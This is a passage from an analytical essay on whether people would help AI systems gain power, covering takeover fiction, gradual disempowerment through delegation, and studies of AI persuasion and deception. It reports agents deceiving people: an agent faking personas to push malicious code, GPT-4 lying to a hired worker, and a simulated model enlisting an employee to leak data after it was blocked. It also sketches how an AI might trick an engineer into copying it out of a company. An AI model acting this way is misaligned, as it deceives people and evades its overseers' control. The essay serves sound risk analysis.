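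Some of this needs very little intelligence from the program. Ordinary games already test players, rank them and hand out rewards, and AI agents already hire people through websites. But the plot also requires the dying Sobol to have foreseen what detectives, generals and hackers would do long after his death. Suarez gives the superhuman intelligence to the program's dead author instead of the machine. *Daemon* makes it easy to imagine a simple program recruiting people, but gives much less reason to think that such a program could beat organised opponents.

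### Devotion

The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) includes an ally missing from the takeover scenarios, a man who wants an AI to run the world. John Greer needs the American government's approval to start Samaritan, a surveillance AI, so he secretly recruits and steers a group of activists who hate surveillance. They put officials on trial, a bomb destroys the courthouse, and a frightened senator approves Samaritan, which means the activists have helped to create what they most opposed. Greer then asks Samaritan for orders.

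Samaritan rigs elections, crashes markets and finds gifted recruits through an online puzzle. Its operatives kill people for it. Control, a senior official who is supposed to be using Samaritan, finds that it refuses her requests and has kept her out of its plans. Greer, by contrast, knowingly serves Samaritan and never wavers. When he learns that only Harold Finch can activate a virus that would destroy Samaritan, he locks himself in a room with Finch and lets Samaritan remove the air. Greer dies, but Finch escapes with the help of the Machine, an AI he built. Finch then defeats Samaritan by releasing the virus, knowing it will also destroy the Machine.

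### Open war

*The Terminator* (1984) leaves little room for human helpers. Skynet, a computer built for the American military, starts a nuclear war and then tries to exterminate the survivors. It has nothing to offer them, so they fight. They win, which is why Skynet sends an assassin back in time to kill their leader's mother.

Even the *Terminator* series has human helpers, mostly before the war. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Miles Dyson is designing the processor that will lead to Skynet, without knowing what it will do. When he learns the truth, he helps destroy his work and dies doing it. In *Terminator 3* (2003), a general gives Skynet control of military networks to stop a computer virus, and finds out too late that Skynet was the virus. The television spin-off *The Sarah Connor Chronicles* also includes "Greys", people who work for the machines during the war.

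### What can a story establish?

A story can show that an idea is coherent enough for readers to follow, and it can reveal a possibility they had missed. Wintermute shows that an AI might need people because of a law rather than a lack of ability. Greer's activists show that an AI's enemies could be useful to it. Such cases are worth checking, but the stories are not evidence of how often they would happen.

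Counting stories is a poor way to estimate how often people would help a machine, because writers choose their plots for drama. If Case had refused the job, or Caleb had reported Ava to Nathan, there would have been no story. Fiction therefore contains far more successful recruitment than we should expect in life. It also favours a single decisive act by a named character. Helena's note to her husband is more dramatic than a million orders for cheap labour, but Busman may well be right that the orders did the damage.

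These stories are more useful when read for what each writer had to arrange to make the help succeed. In *Colossus*, Jones needed a government that would build a computer it could never switch off. In *Ex Machina*, Garland needed an isolated house and one susceptible visitor with no colleague to talk to. In *Daemon*, Suarez needed a man who foresaw almost everything before he died. A story deserves more attention if its arrangement looks easy to come by, but it is a poor guide to any real situation that lacks that arrangement.

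Fiction could also matter by shaping what people think about AI, or what AI models learn from their training text. Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), an early story about cyberspace, inspired many computer scientists, and a 2001 book about it includes an essay by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. But this isn't evidence that any of the stories above influenced the people who write takeover scenarios. Karnofsky's human allies, who take an AI's money and acquire property for it, look a lot like Suarez's operatives. He could have thought of them without reading a novel, since anyone who wonders how a program without a body could act in the physical world is likely to think of hiring people.

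## Would people hand power to AI knowingly?

Busman, the business manager in *R.U.R.*, blamed the robots' victory partly on the customers who kept ordering them. Those customers were engaged in willing delegation, which means choosing to hand decisions or resources to AI without being deceived about the transfer. People already do this every day. It is less clear whether they would continue until they could no longer take the power back, and whether they would notice, since someone can know about every transfer without knowing what the transfers add up to.

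### How delegation becomes hard to reverse

Suppose an insurer employs 300 people to settle claims, and an AI system can settle most claims in seconds, for much less money and with fewer complaints. The insurer gives the system the simple claims first and the difficult ones later. This is a reasonable decision, and customers get their money sooner.

Other insurers then have to follow. One that keeps its 300 claims handlers must charge higher premiums, so it loses customers. Its managers may think the industry is becoming too dependent on AI, but their refusal would not change that. Suppose there are ten insurers. Each one that delegates gains 3 units of profit but adds to a shared danger that costs every insurer 1 unit, itself included. Whatever the others do, an insurer is 2 units better off if it delegates. If all ten delegate, each gains 3 and loses 10, so each ends up 7 units worse off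 than if none had. They could fully understand this and still delegate. A rule that bound all ten would help them, so they would have a reason to ask for one, unless the danger fell only on people outside the industry.

As people rely on AI, human skill and oversight shrink. Suppose an insurer keeps twenty claims handlers to check an AI system's decisions. The first twenty have settled thousands of claims themselves and can spot a bad decision. But young people stop training for the job, and the handlers' successors have only ever watched the system work. They approve nearly everything because the system is nearly always right.

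Eventually it costs too much to go back to human staff. If the insurer discovers that its system has been rejecting claims for terrible reasons, replacing it with people would mean hiring and training hundreds of them in a trade that hardly exists any more, while its rivals keep using their own systems. The insurer will probably patch the system or buy another one.

This delegation would matter a great deal only if it spread beyond insurance to banks, ministries and armies. In these scenarios people give AI systems power, so the systems don't have to seize it, at least at first. They therefore need far less ability than Bostrom's superintelligence, and in the mildest versions never have to overpower anyone. As long as little goes visibly wrong, ordinary commercial incentives can explain why people keep delegating. If there are repeated disasters, the incentives must be strong enough to outweigh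 them, which makes the scenario harder to believe.

### Why institutions need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen to a whole civilisation. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many ordinary replacements of people by AI, with no seizure of power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without people. They think the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't depend on people.

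Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to tasks the machines couldn't do. AI might eventually do nearly all cognitive work, including whatever new tasks appear. People would then lose their main source of income, and companies would lose their main reason to make what people want.

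Several things could speed up the shift from human workers to AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must observe minimum wages and safety standards for people but have few such duties for AI. Once a job looks likely to disappear, fewer people train for it, so employers need AI sooner.

The early stages of automation may look good. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economic simulations, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. People might even stay rich throughout, living on investments or state payments, while having less and less say in the economy. They call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

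Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This check was never very reliable, and AI could weaken it further. AI systems can write, recommend and even consume stories and political arguments, so an idea could spread because it suits them, regardless of its effect on people. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

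States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies, ran its offices with AI and kept order with autonomous weapons would need much less consent. The nearest existing comparison is the "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue. Its citizens pay little tax and tend to take less part in politics, and its rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

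Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence these institutions have on one another can do harm as easily as good. A government can regulate a market, but companies that profit from automation can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and weaker rules then let them automate more. Fixing a problem in one institution can also move it to another. If people lose their wages, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on it, and the state would gain power over them just as it lost its main reasons to listen to them.

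No AI has to plot anything for all this to happen. Each system could do exactly what its owner asks.

The argument depends on how much of people's influence comes from being needed. Most pensioners no longer work, yet politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. Both cases are difficulties for the argument because they suggest that votes and laws can protect people whose labour the state could do without. But pensioners have working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still needs Norwegians to run it. Neither case shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that today's protections would survive in such a state, but much weaker reasons to be confident that they would fail.

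### Could people keep control anyway?

One objection is that AI systems have human owners, and if engineers solve alignment, the systems will do what those owners want. An owner with an honest and very capable AI could also ask it whether he was losing influence and what to do about it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI labour would be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely, and that companies that insisted on close oversight would lose to those that didn't. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example is weaker support for the claim that people would lose power to AI. Honest advice would also help owners more than Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, although an owner who learned that the race was ruinous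 would still have to persuade the others to stop.

Even if the objection succeeds, it is not very comforting. If a few thousand shareholders kept control of aligned AI and needed nothing from anyone else, nearly all humans would have lost control, even though humanity had not.

While they still have influence, voters could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to support human work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest all of these measures but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that refuse such rules may become the most powerful. If wages rise before they collapse, voters will also have to choose restrictions while AI is making them richer.

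Some people in the industry say they want rules. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Its rival Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Both companies kept building more capable models. The ten insurers would behave this way if they understood their situation, but so would a company that wanted a reputation for caution without giving anything up. It is hard to tell these motives apart until a legislature proposes a binding rule.

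There is some evidence that a company can still take back what it has handed over to AI. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

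OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that new security rules restricted work on its Astra model in August. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers ran other models on the idle machines. This made up for about 85% of the fall, and the total hardly changed. Restricting one dangerous system may do little to reduce how much people rely on AI overall.

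People could also train AIs to compete with those of companies and governments. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose "AI delegates" that would represent people's interests and keep up with the pace of an automated economy. If a ministry's AI drafts a law that no human could follow, a citizen's AI could explain it and object. Rival AIs might also expose one another's misbehaviour, which would be very useful against a misaligned system that was hiding something. But delegates would not restore the bargaining power people had when others needed their work, so those in power would still need some other reason to listen to them.

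### How much do people hand over today?

AI companies publish unusually detailed figures on how much of their own work they delegate to AI. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises a second OpenAI report, published in November. In October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in August.

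Agents also became more reliable. In October, they completed without intervention an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The results were also very uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

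Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic relied partly on Claude's own ratings to calculate the figure, so it deserves some caution.

AI companies have clearly taken the first step. The best evidence for the second, the pressure on rivals to follow, comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If so, a company that stopped delegating work to AI would soon fall behind. But this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR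 found most informative.

There are early signs of the third step, the decline of human skill and oversight. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with problems in their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team dropped them to work on other improvements instead. Staff report that agents are very good at solving these problems. This saves time, but it may also mean that fewer people learn how the systems work. At Anthropic, Claude writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, which gives the company a strong incentive to review less or to let Claude do more of the reviewing.

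OpenAI's researchers don't seem reluctant to go further. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and it is easier to give up colleagues' jobs in a survey than in practice, but the answer suggests how hard it would already feel to do without AI.

People at OpenAI still make the decisions that matter most. They set research priorities and decide whether to release a model. In August, high-level planning was a tiny share of what agents produced. In the first half of the year, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. This division of labour may not last. One researcher interviewed for the November report had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

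AI companies are also a special case. Their staff understand the technology, enjoy using it and can check much of its work by running the code it writes. A tax office or a hospital might delegate more slowly, or just as fast but with less checking.

Competition can't fully explain why people hand decisions to AI, because they also do it in their private lives, where no rival forces them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the chatbot might distort the user's view of reality, that the user might leave moral judgements to it, and that the user might leave important personal decisions to it. The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the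 time, though that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. If moderate cases are included, at least one of the risks was present in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Over 50 to 100 exchanges, some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. They seem to have sent the messages almost unchanged. A few later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

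Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. They may like to defer to AI, or they may not see the harm until later. Either way, a company that trains its models on user approval has an incentive to make these conversations more common. In conversations that users submitted as feedback, the risks appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of users who send feedback may have changed.

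This is only weak evidence about a takeover. Someone who lets Claude write his love letters can stop at any time, and he has given it no power over anyone else. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deference isn't always harmful, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. They link deference to gradual disempowerment only indirectly. They expect people who work with AI to outcompete people who work alone, well before AI replaces either group. If the people who work with AI let it make their value judgements, the economy and culture could drift away from what people want even while people still hold every job.

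### Complicity and reasonable mistakes

Delegation counts as complicity only if the people who delegate could easily see the harm, and most of them can't. The insurer's managers had good reasons to use the system and no sign that it would harm anyone. Even if thousands of such decisions together leave people powerless, each one may have been reasonable.

Suppose an auditor tells a board that the company's AI system has been hiding errors, and the board gives the system more authority anyway because a rival has just done the same. The directors are complicit because they knew about the problem. Competition is a partial excuse, since refusing might only have bankrupted the company, but they could also have asked for a rule that bound their rivals. A company loses that excuse if it says it can't stop alone and then lobbies against a law that would make everyone stop.

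People can also be careless without being complicit. A board is careless if, to save a little more money, it dismisses all the staff who could run the business without AI. It may have no reason to suspect that relying on AI is a mistake, but if it is one, the board can no longer reverse it. The board could avoid this by keeping enough trained staff to run the business without AI and checking every year that they still can.

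"Takeover" is a debatable word for the result. Suppose thousands of AI systems pursue better sales figures and crime statistics, their decisions shape the future more than anyone else's, and people can no longer stop them. This fits the broad definition of an AI takeover, because goals that are harmless in one department can be very undesirable when they govern a whole society. It would be a human takeover if a few owners could still switch the systems off.

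The word "takeover" can mislead because it suggests that somebody planned it. Inspectors who expected a plot might test every AI system for disloyalty, find none, and conclude that people were safe. But a seizure of power could still follow if some of the systems running the factories and the police turned out to be misaligned, as in the second part of Christiano's essay.

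## How well can AI deceive or persuade people into helping?

An AI can get help without trickery from people who willingly delegate to it, but to get help they would refuse to give, it has to mislead them or change their minds. It could hide that it is an AI, hide what a request is for, or use arguments to change what a person wants.

Suppose a misaligned AI wants an engineer to copy it to a computer outside the company. It could pose as a colleague from another office, write openly as the company's AI and call the copy a routine backup, or tell her the truth and persuade her that it ought to be free. Checking who sent the message would protect her from the false colleague, and asking her manager about the backup would probably expose that lie. Neither check would help if the AI had persuaded her, because she would know what she was doing and want to do it.

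Some takeover plans need more deception than others. If an AI lies to an engineer about a backup, the lie only has to last until the engineer has made the copy. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 needed the votes of six committee members, and its successors then had to keep officials' trust until 2030. To win over a whole public, an AI would have to change the opinions of millions of people who talk to one another and have years to change their minds again.

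### Deceiving strangers

The clearest real case of an AI hiding both its identity and its purpose occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The exercise had open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The agent was trying to complete the exercise, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

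The maintainer refused, partly because a student in Texas, Sinan Can Demir, had noticed the code and warned him. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir didn't realise he was arguing with an AI. When two accounts disagreed with him, he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude to help him evaluate it, and confirmed he had been right.

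The agent hid from Demir that it was an AI, but anyone with the skill could run the code to see what it did. Many requests are harder to check. AISI also thinks that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The incident is weak evidence of how often this would happen. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise legitimately. AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic nevertheless called the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). AISI has since built a test for such behaviour with a simulated internet, and *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports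 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a similar tendency to deceive.

People are already suspicious of strangers online, but suspicion doesn't let them tell humans from AIs. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a decision with either an AI or another person, and truthfully told them which it was. Everyone who talked to the AI believed it was an AI, but only 64% of those who talked to a human believed it was a human.

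### From the AI box to controlled experiments

In the best-known early test of whether an AI could persuade people to release it, a human played the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky ran the test in 2002 to answer people who thought they could simply keep a dangerous AI locked in a "box". He played the AI in a text conversation lasting at least two hours, and a volunteer played the guard, who could refuse to release him for any reason or none. Yudkowsky reported that his first two guards both let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

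The players agreed to keep the conversations private, so outsiders know only the results. The guards may have given in to an argument that would work on a real guard, or to one that works only in a game, such as that a win for the AI would make people take the danger seriously. All five guards were interested enough in the question to play. If everyone reported honestly, the games show that some people who expect to refuse can change their minds within hours, but not how many people would or why.

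Researchers have since run large experiments with comparison groups. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi and colleagues (2024) had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans, with a plausible range of 26% to 161%. An 81.7% increase in odds would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

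*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade people on 707 political issues, using 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the AI moved them 9.4 points towards the position it argued for. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them an estimated 15.9 points.

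Personal information added less than one point, which suggests that AI doesn't need to know much about people to persuade them. The number of factual claims the AI made mattered more. About 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive versions were wrong, compared with 16% on average. But when the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive. The AI's persuasiveness seems to have come from the number of claims, and the errors were probably a by-product.

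The strongest results so far come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. These groups included the winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

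| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without these limits | About 13–14 |

The AI won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it only tied with the coached debaters. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that AI has a special power to persuade people. The findings on honesty are less reassuring, because the share of the persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with people's sense that it had lied.

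These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An AI could still benefit from the full effect if it needed one approval the same afternoon, but it would have to keep talking to people if it needed public support a year later. Many people talk to AI every day, but the experiments don't establish whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make it grow.

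### From an opinion to a dangerous act

People can change their opinions without acting on them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could get people to act. They recruited 14,779 British adults and asked them to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one study and 19.7 points in another.

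Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed people's opinions and how many extra petition signatures it won. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Changing an opponent's mind and getting a sympathiser to act seem to be different tasks. If the same is true of more serious acts than signing a petition, an AI company should worry less about the employees most critical of AI and more about those who already partly agree with the AI's goals.

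AI can also persuade people to give away small sums of money. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years, increased donations by about 7 pence, while the AI increased them by 21 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Advice alone from an AI had much less effect. Maier and colleagues offered people a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to charity. Those who discussed it with an AI promised £25.80 on average, those who discussed it with a person £28.30, and those who got no advice £30.40. The differences could easily be due to chance, although people rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

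The AI in that experiment was instructed to advise, and it mostly went along with what people already wanted. When the researchers gave the model the choice directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity every time. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37. Trusting an AI therefore doesn't automatically change what people do. A misaligned AI with its own goal would presumably try harder to persuade people.

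All these acts are easy and legal. An engineer who copied a model out of her company could lose her career or go to prison, and it would be reckless to assume that a 20-point effect on petitions carries over to her. No experiment described here tested anything close to that. But an engineer who has been tricked into thinking she is making a backup doesn't know she is taking a risk, so the risk won't deter her. The gap between opinion and action is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI could argue people into dangerous help, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could trick them into it.

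### Employees of an AI company

The staff of the company that builds the AI are in the most sensitive position. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) argues that a misaligned AI would probably try to manipulate them, that it would probably succeed unless the company took special precautions, and that the result could be catastrophic.

They expect an attempt because employees can give the AI more access, share secrets or release it, and because security experts often regard people as the weakest part of a system. Many employees would also work with the AI every day, giving it plenty of opportunities. They expect the AI to succeed because it would often know more about the technical details than the person checking its work, and because a company in a race is eager to hear that a precaution is unnecessary.

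Dassanayake and colleagues divide manipulation into incentives, persuasion and deception. Incentives include bribes and blackmail. Persuasion can use reasons that seem sound or exploit emotions and biases. Deception can mean lying or leaving out a fact that would change someone's mind.

In their most worrying example, an AI that helps with safety research earns a reputation for useful work, and over many months the staff come to see safety rules as obstacles to that work. None of them thinks they are betraying the company. Reversing this change in what staff believe is much harder than repairing a software flaw.

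The weakest part of the argument is the claim that manipulation would probably succeed. Dassanayake and colleagues thought that the models of 2025 probably couldn't sustain such a campaign, and much of their evidence came from short conversations with strangers. Employees, by contrast, have colleagues, and important changes often need more than one person's approval. Dassanayake and colleagues also suggested that companies could, for the time being, argue that their models were too poor at manipulation to be dangerous, but that is harder to argue now that AI has beaten world-champion debaters.

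Levy and colleagues divide the risk that an AI misleads an employee into a bad decision into four steps. The employee discusses the decision with the AI, the AI tries to mislead her, she is convinced, and her decision takes effect. If the chances of these steps were 90%, 10%, 30% and 50%, any one decision would have about a 1.4% chance of going wrong, and a company that made 200 such decisions a year could expect two or three bad ones. These numbers are invented, and the one for how often the AI would try is especially uncertain. Levy and colleagues expect today's models to try extremely rarely unless they are told to or have a stake in the outcome.

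Levy and colleagues also asked eight researchers to judge five scenarios, including a chief executive who relaxes safety standards and an engineer who approves flawed code. On average, the researchers thought that a scheming AI would raise the chance of a bad decision by 20 to 30 percentage points, but their estimates varied widely. On the flawed code, one expected an increase of less than 5 points because other AI systems would catch the flaw, while several expected more than 30. These are guesses from a small group, and they differ partly because some researchers assumed working safeguards and others assumed the safeguards had already failed. Levy and colleagues add that a failed attempt at persuasion could make people safer, since an employee who notices a bad argument may trust the AI less afterwards.

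### A simulated employee

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which an AI coached an employee to disclose confidential information. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company was overstating the safety of a new model. It raised the matter with managers and then with the company's leaders, who told it to drop it. It tried to alert outsiders itself, but the system blocked it.

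The AI then turned to a junior employee, who was frightened but half willing. It gave her evidence, told her how the information could still get out, and helped her word a message that she posted to researchers at other companies. It also warned her of the risks and said several times that it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career. She approached it on her own more than once.

The employee knew she was dealing with an AI and knew what the message was for, so this wasn't deception. The AI also had a legitimate concern. But when it met a restriction on what it could do, it looked for a person the restriction didn't apply to, and an AI with a bad cause could do the same.

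Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted only the runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside the company. This happened in 9 of the 260 runs, three with Claude Opus 4.7 and one with each of six other models. The remaining six models, including Opus 4.5, never did it. The researchers give no figure for coaching because they could not reliably score it automatically, but they saw similar or more blatant behaviour from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

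They advise caution even about the figures they have. They searched deliberately for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so the rates can't be used to rank the models or predict what happens in ordinary use. A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. The most important limitation is that an AI played the employee, so the simulation is evidence that a model may try to enlist someone, but not of whether a real junior researcher would have posted the message.

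### Do convictions and comparing notes protect people?

Sceptics can reply that people are stubborn about what matters to them, and some of the evidence supports this. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, its effects mostly wore off, and it prompted action mainly among people who already agreed. Levy and colleagues also expect that changing strong opinions would take many conversations.

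Other evidence suggests the opposite. In the 2025 experiments, people who disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. They had further to move, which may explain part of the difference. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of those who began as opponents ended up on the AI's side, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. But many of the issues were ordinary policy matters, such as transport or housing. Few people have deep convictions about those, so the results don't settle whether AI could change one.

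Convictions protect people only when they can see that a conviction is at stake. A security analyst who would never knowingly betray her company may have no strong feelings about whether the fortieth alert of the day is a false alarm, so her loyalty will not stop her from dismissing it if an AI gives her a plausible reason.

The other sceptical argument is that a lie is more likely to be exposed when many people hear it. Suppose everyone who hears a lie has a 10% chance of spotting and reporting it. A lie told to one person has a 90% chance of surviving, but if the AI tells it to fifty people who judge independently, the chance falls to about 0.5%. This is a good reason to think it would be far harder for an AI to deceive a whole public than one employee, and Demir's warning shows how much a single alert person can do.

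The calculation assumes that people judge independently, but AI could make their judgments less independent. Demir began to doubt himself because two people who didn't exist seemed to disagree with him. He then asked Claude for help, and it helped him honestly, even though the agent he was arguing with was also a Claude model. If every copy of a widely used model shared the same hidden aim, people who checked their judgment with their assistants would all be relying on the model that was deceiving them.

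Exposure also has to come in time. If the maintainer had accepted the code before Demir looked at it, the warning could only have limited the damage.

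## Will people work for an AI for money?

An AI that can pay people has much less need to persuade them. A courier doesn't have to like a customer, and rarely asks why a parcel needs to be moved. The AI may not even have to lie, because customers seldom explain their reasons. Paid work is therefore the simplest form of human help for a scenario writer to assume. It also gives a program on a server a way to get things moved in the physical world, which it can't do itself.

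A paid worker may also not know what the work is for. Film studios sometimes give actors only their own scenes, so that nobody can leak the ending. Similarly, anyone with a large project can divide it into small jobs for people who don't see the rest. Krook argues that AI agents could do this with crimes, because each job may be legal and look harmless on its own.

Dividing the work has drawbacks, though. The AI has to write instructions that make sense without the context, and a worker who doesn't know the purpose can't notice when the instructions are wrong. Some jobs are also impossible to disguise. A guard ordered to keep the police out of a building will realise that something odd is happening inside.

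### The worker who solved a CAPTCHA

The best-known case of an AI hiring someone comes from a 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4 by ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. The full record, *The TaskRabbit example*, is less dramatic than Vice's report at the model's release that GPT-4 had tricked a human. Researchers were allowed to help the model when it got stuck on something fairly trivial, because ARC Evals wanted to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach.

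The researchers told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. They gave it a false name, a debit card with $250, and a login for TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described the results in text.

GPT-4 wrote the job description and offered $20, and a worker soon opened the account. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and decided to pass the problem to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced this idea with a better one, which was that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 sent the worker a screenshot of the CAPTCHA, and he solved it.

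At the next puzzle, the worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and told him it had a vision impairment. He solved that puzzle too. But by the time GPT-4 had given him five stars and a 10% tip, the puzzle had expired, and the researchers stopped there.

GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, but people supplied the plan to hire someone, the money and the crucial hint. The test is more informative about the worker, who suspected the truth but accepted a one-line answer. However, he was only one person, and the job looked harmless.

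### A marketplace with more workers than work

Today's agents can use websites without a researcher's help. On RentAHuman, the site where an agent ordered a cold Pepsi, agents can search for workers, book them and pay them from a digital wallet, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

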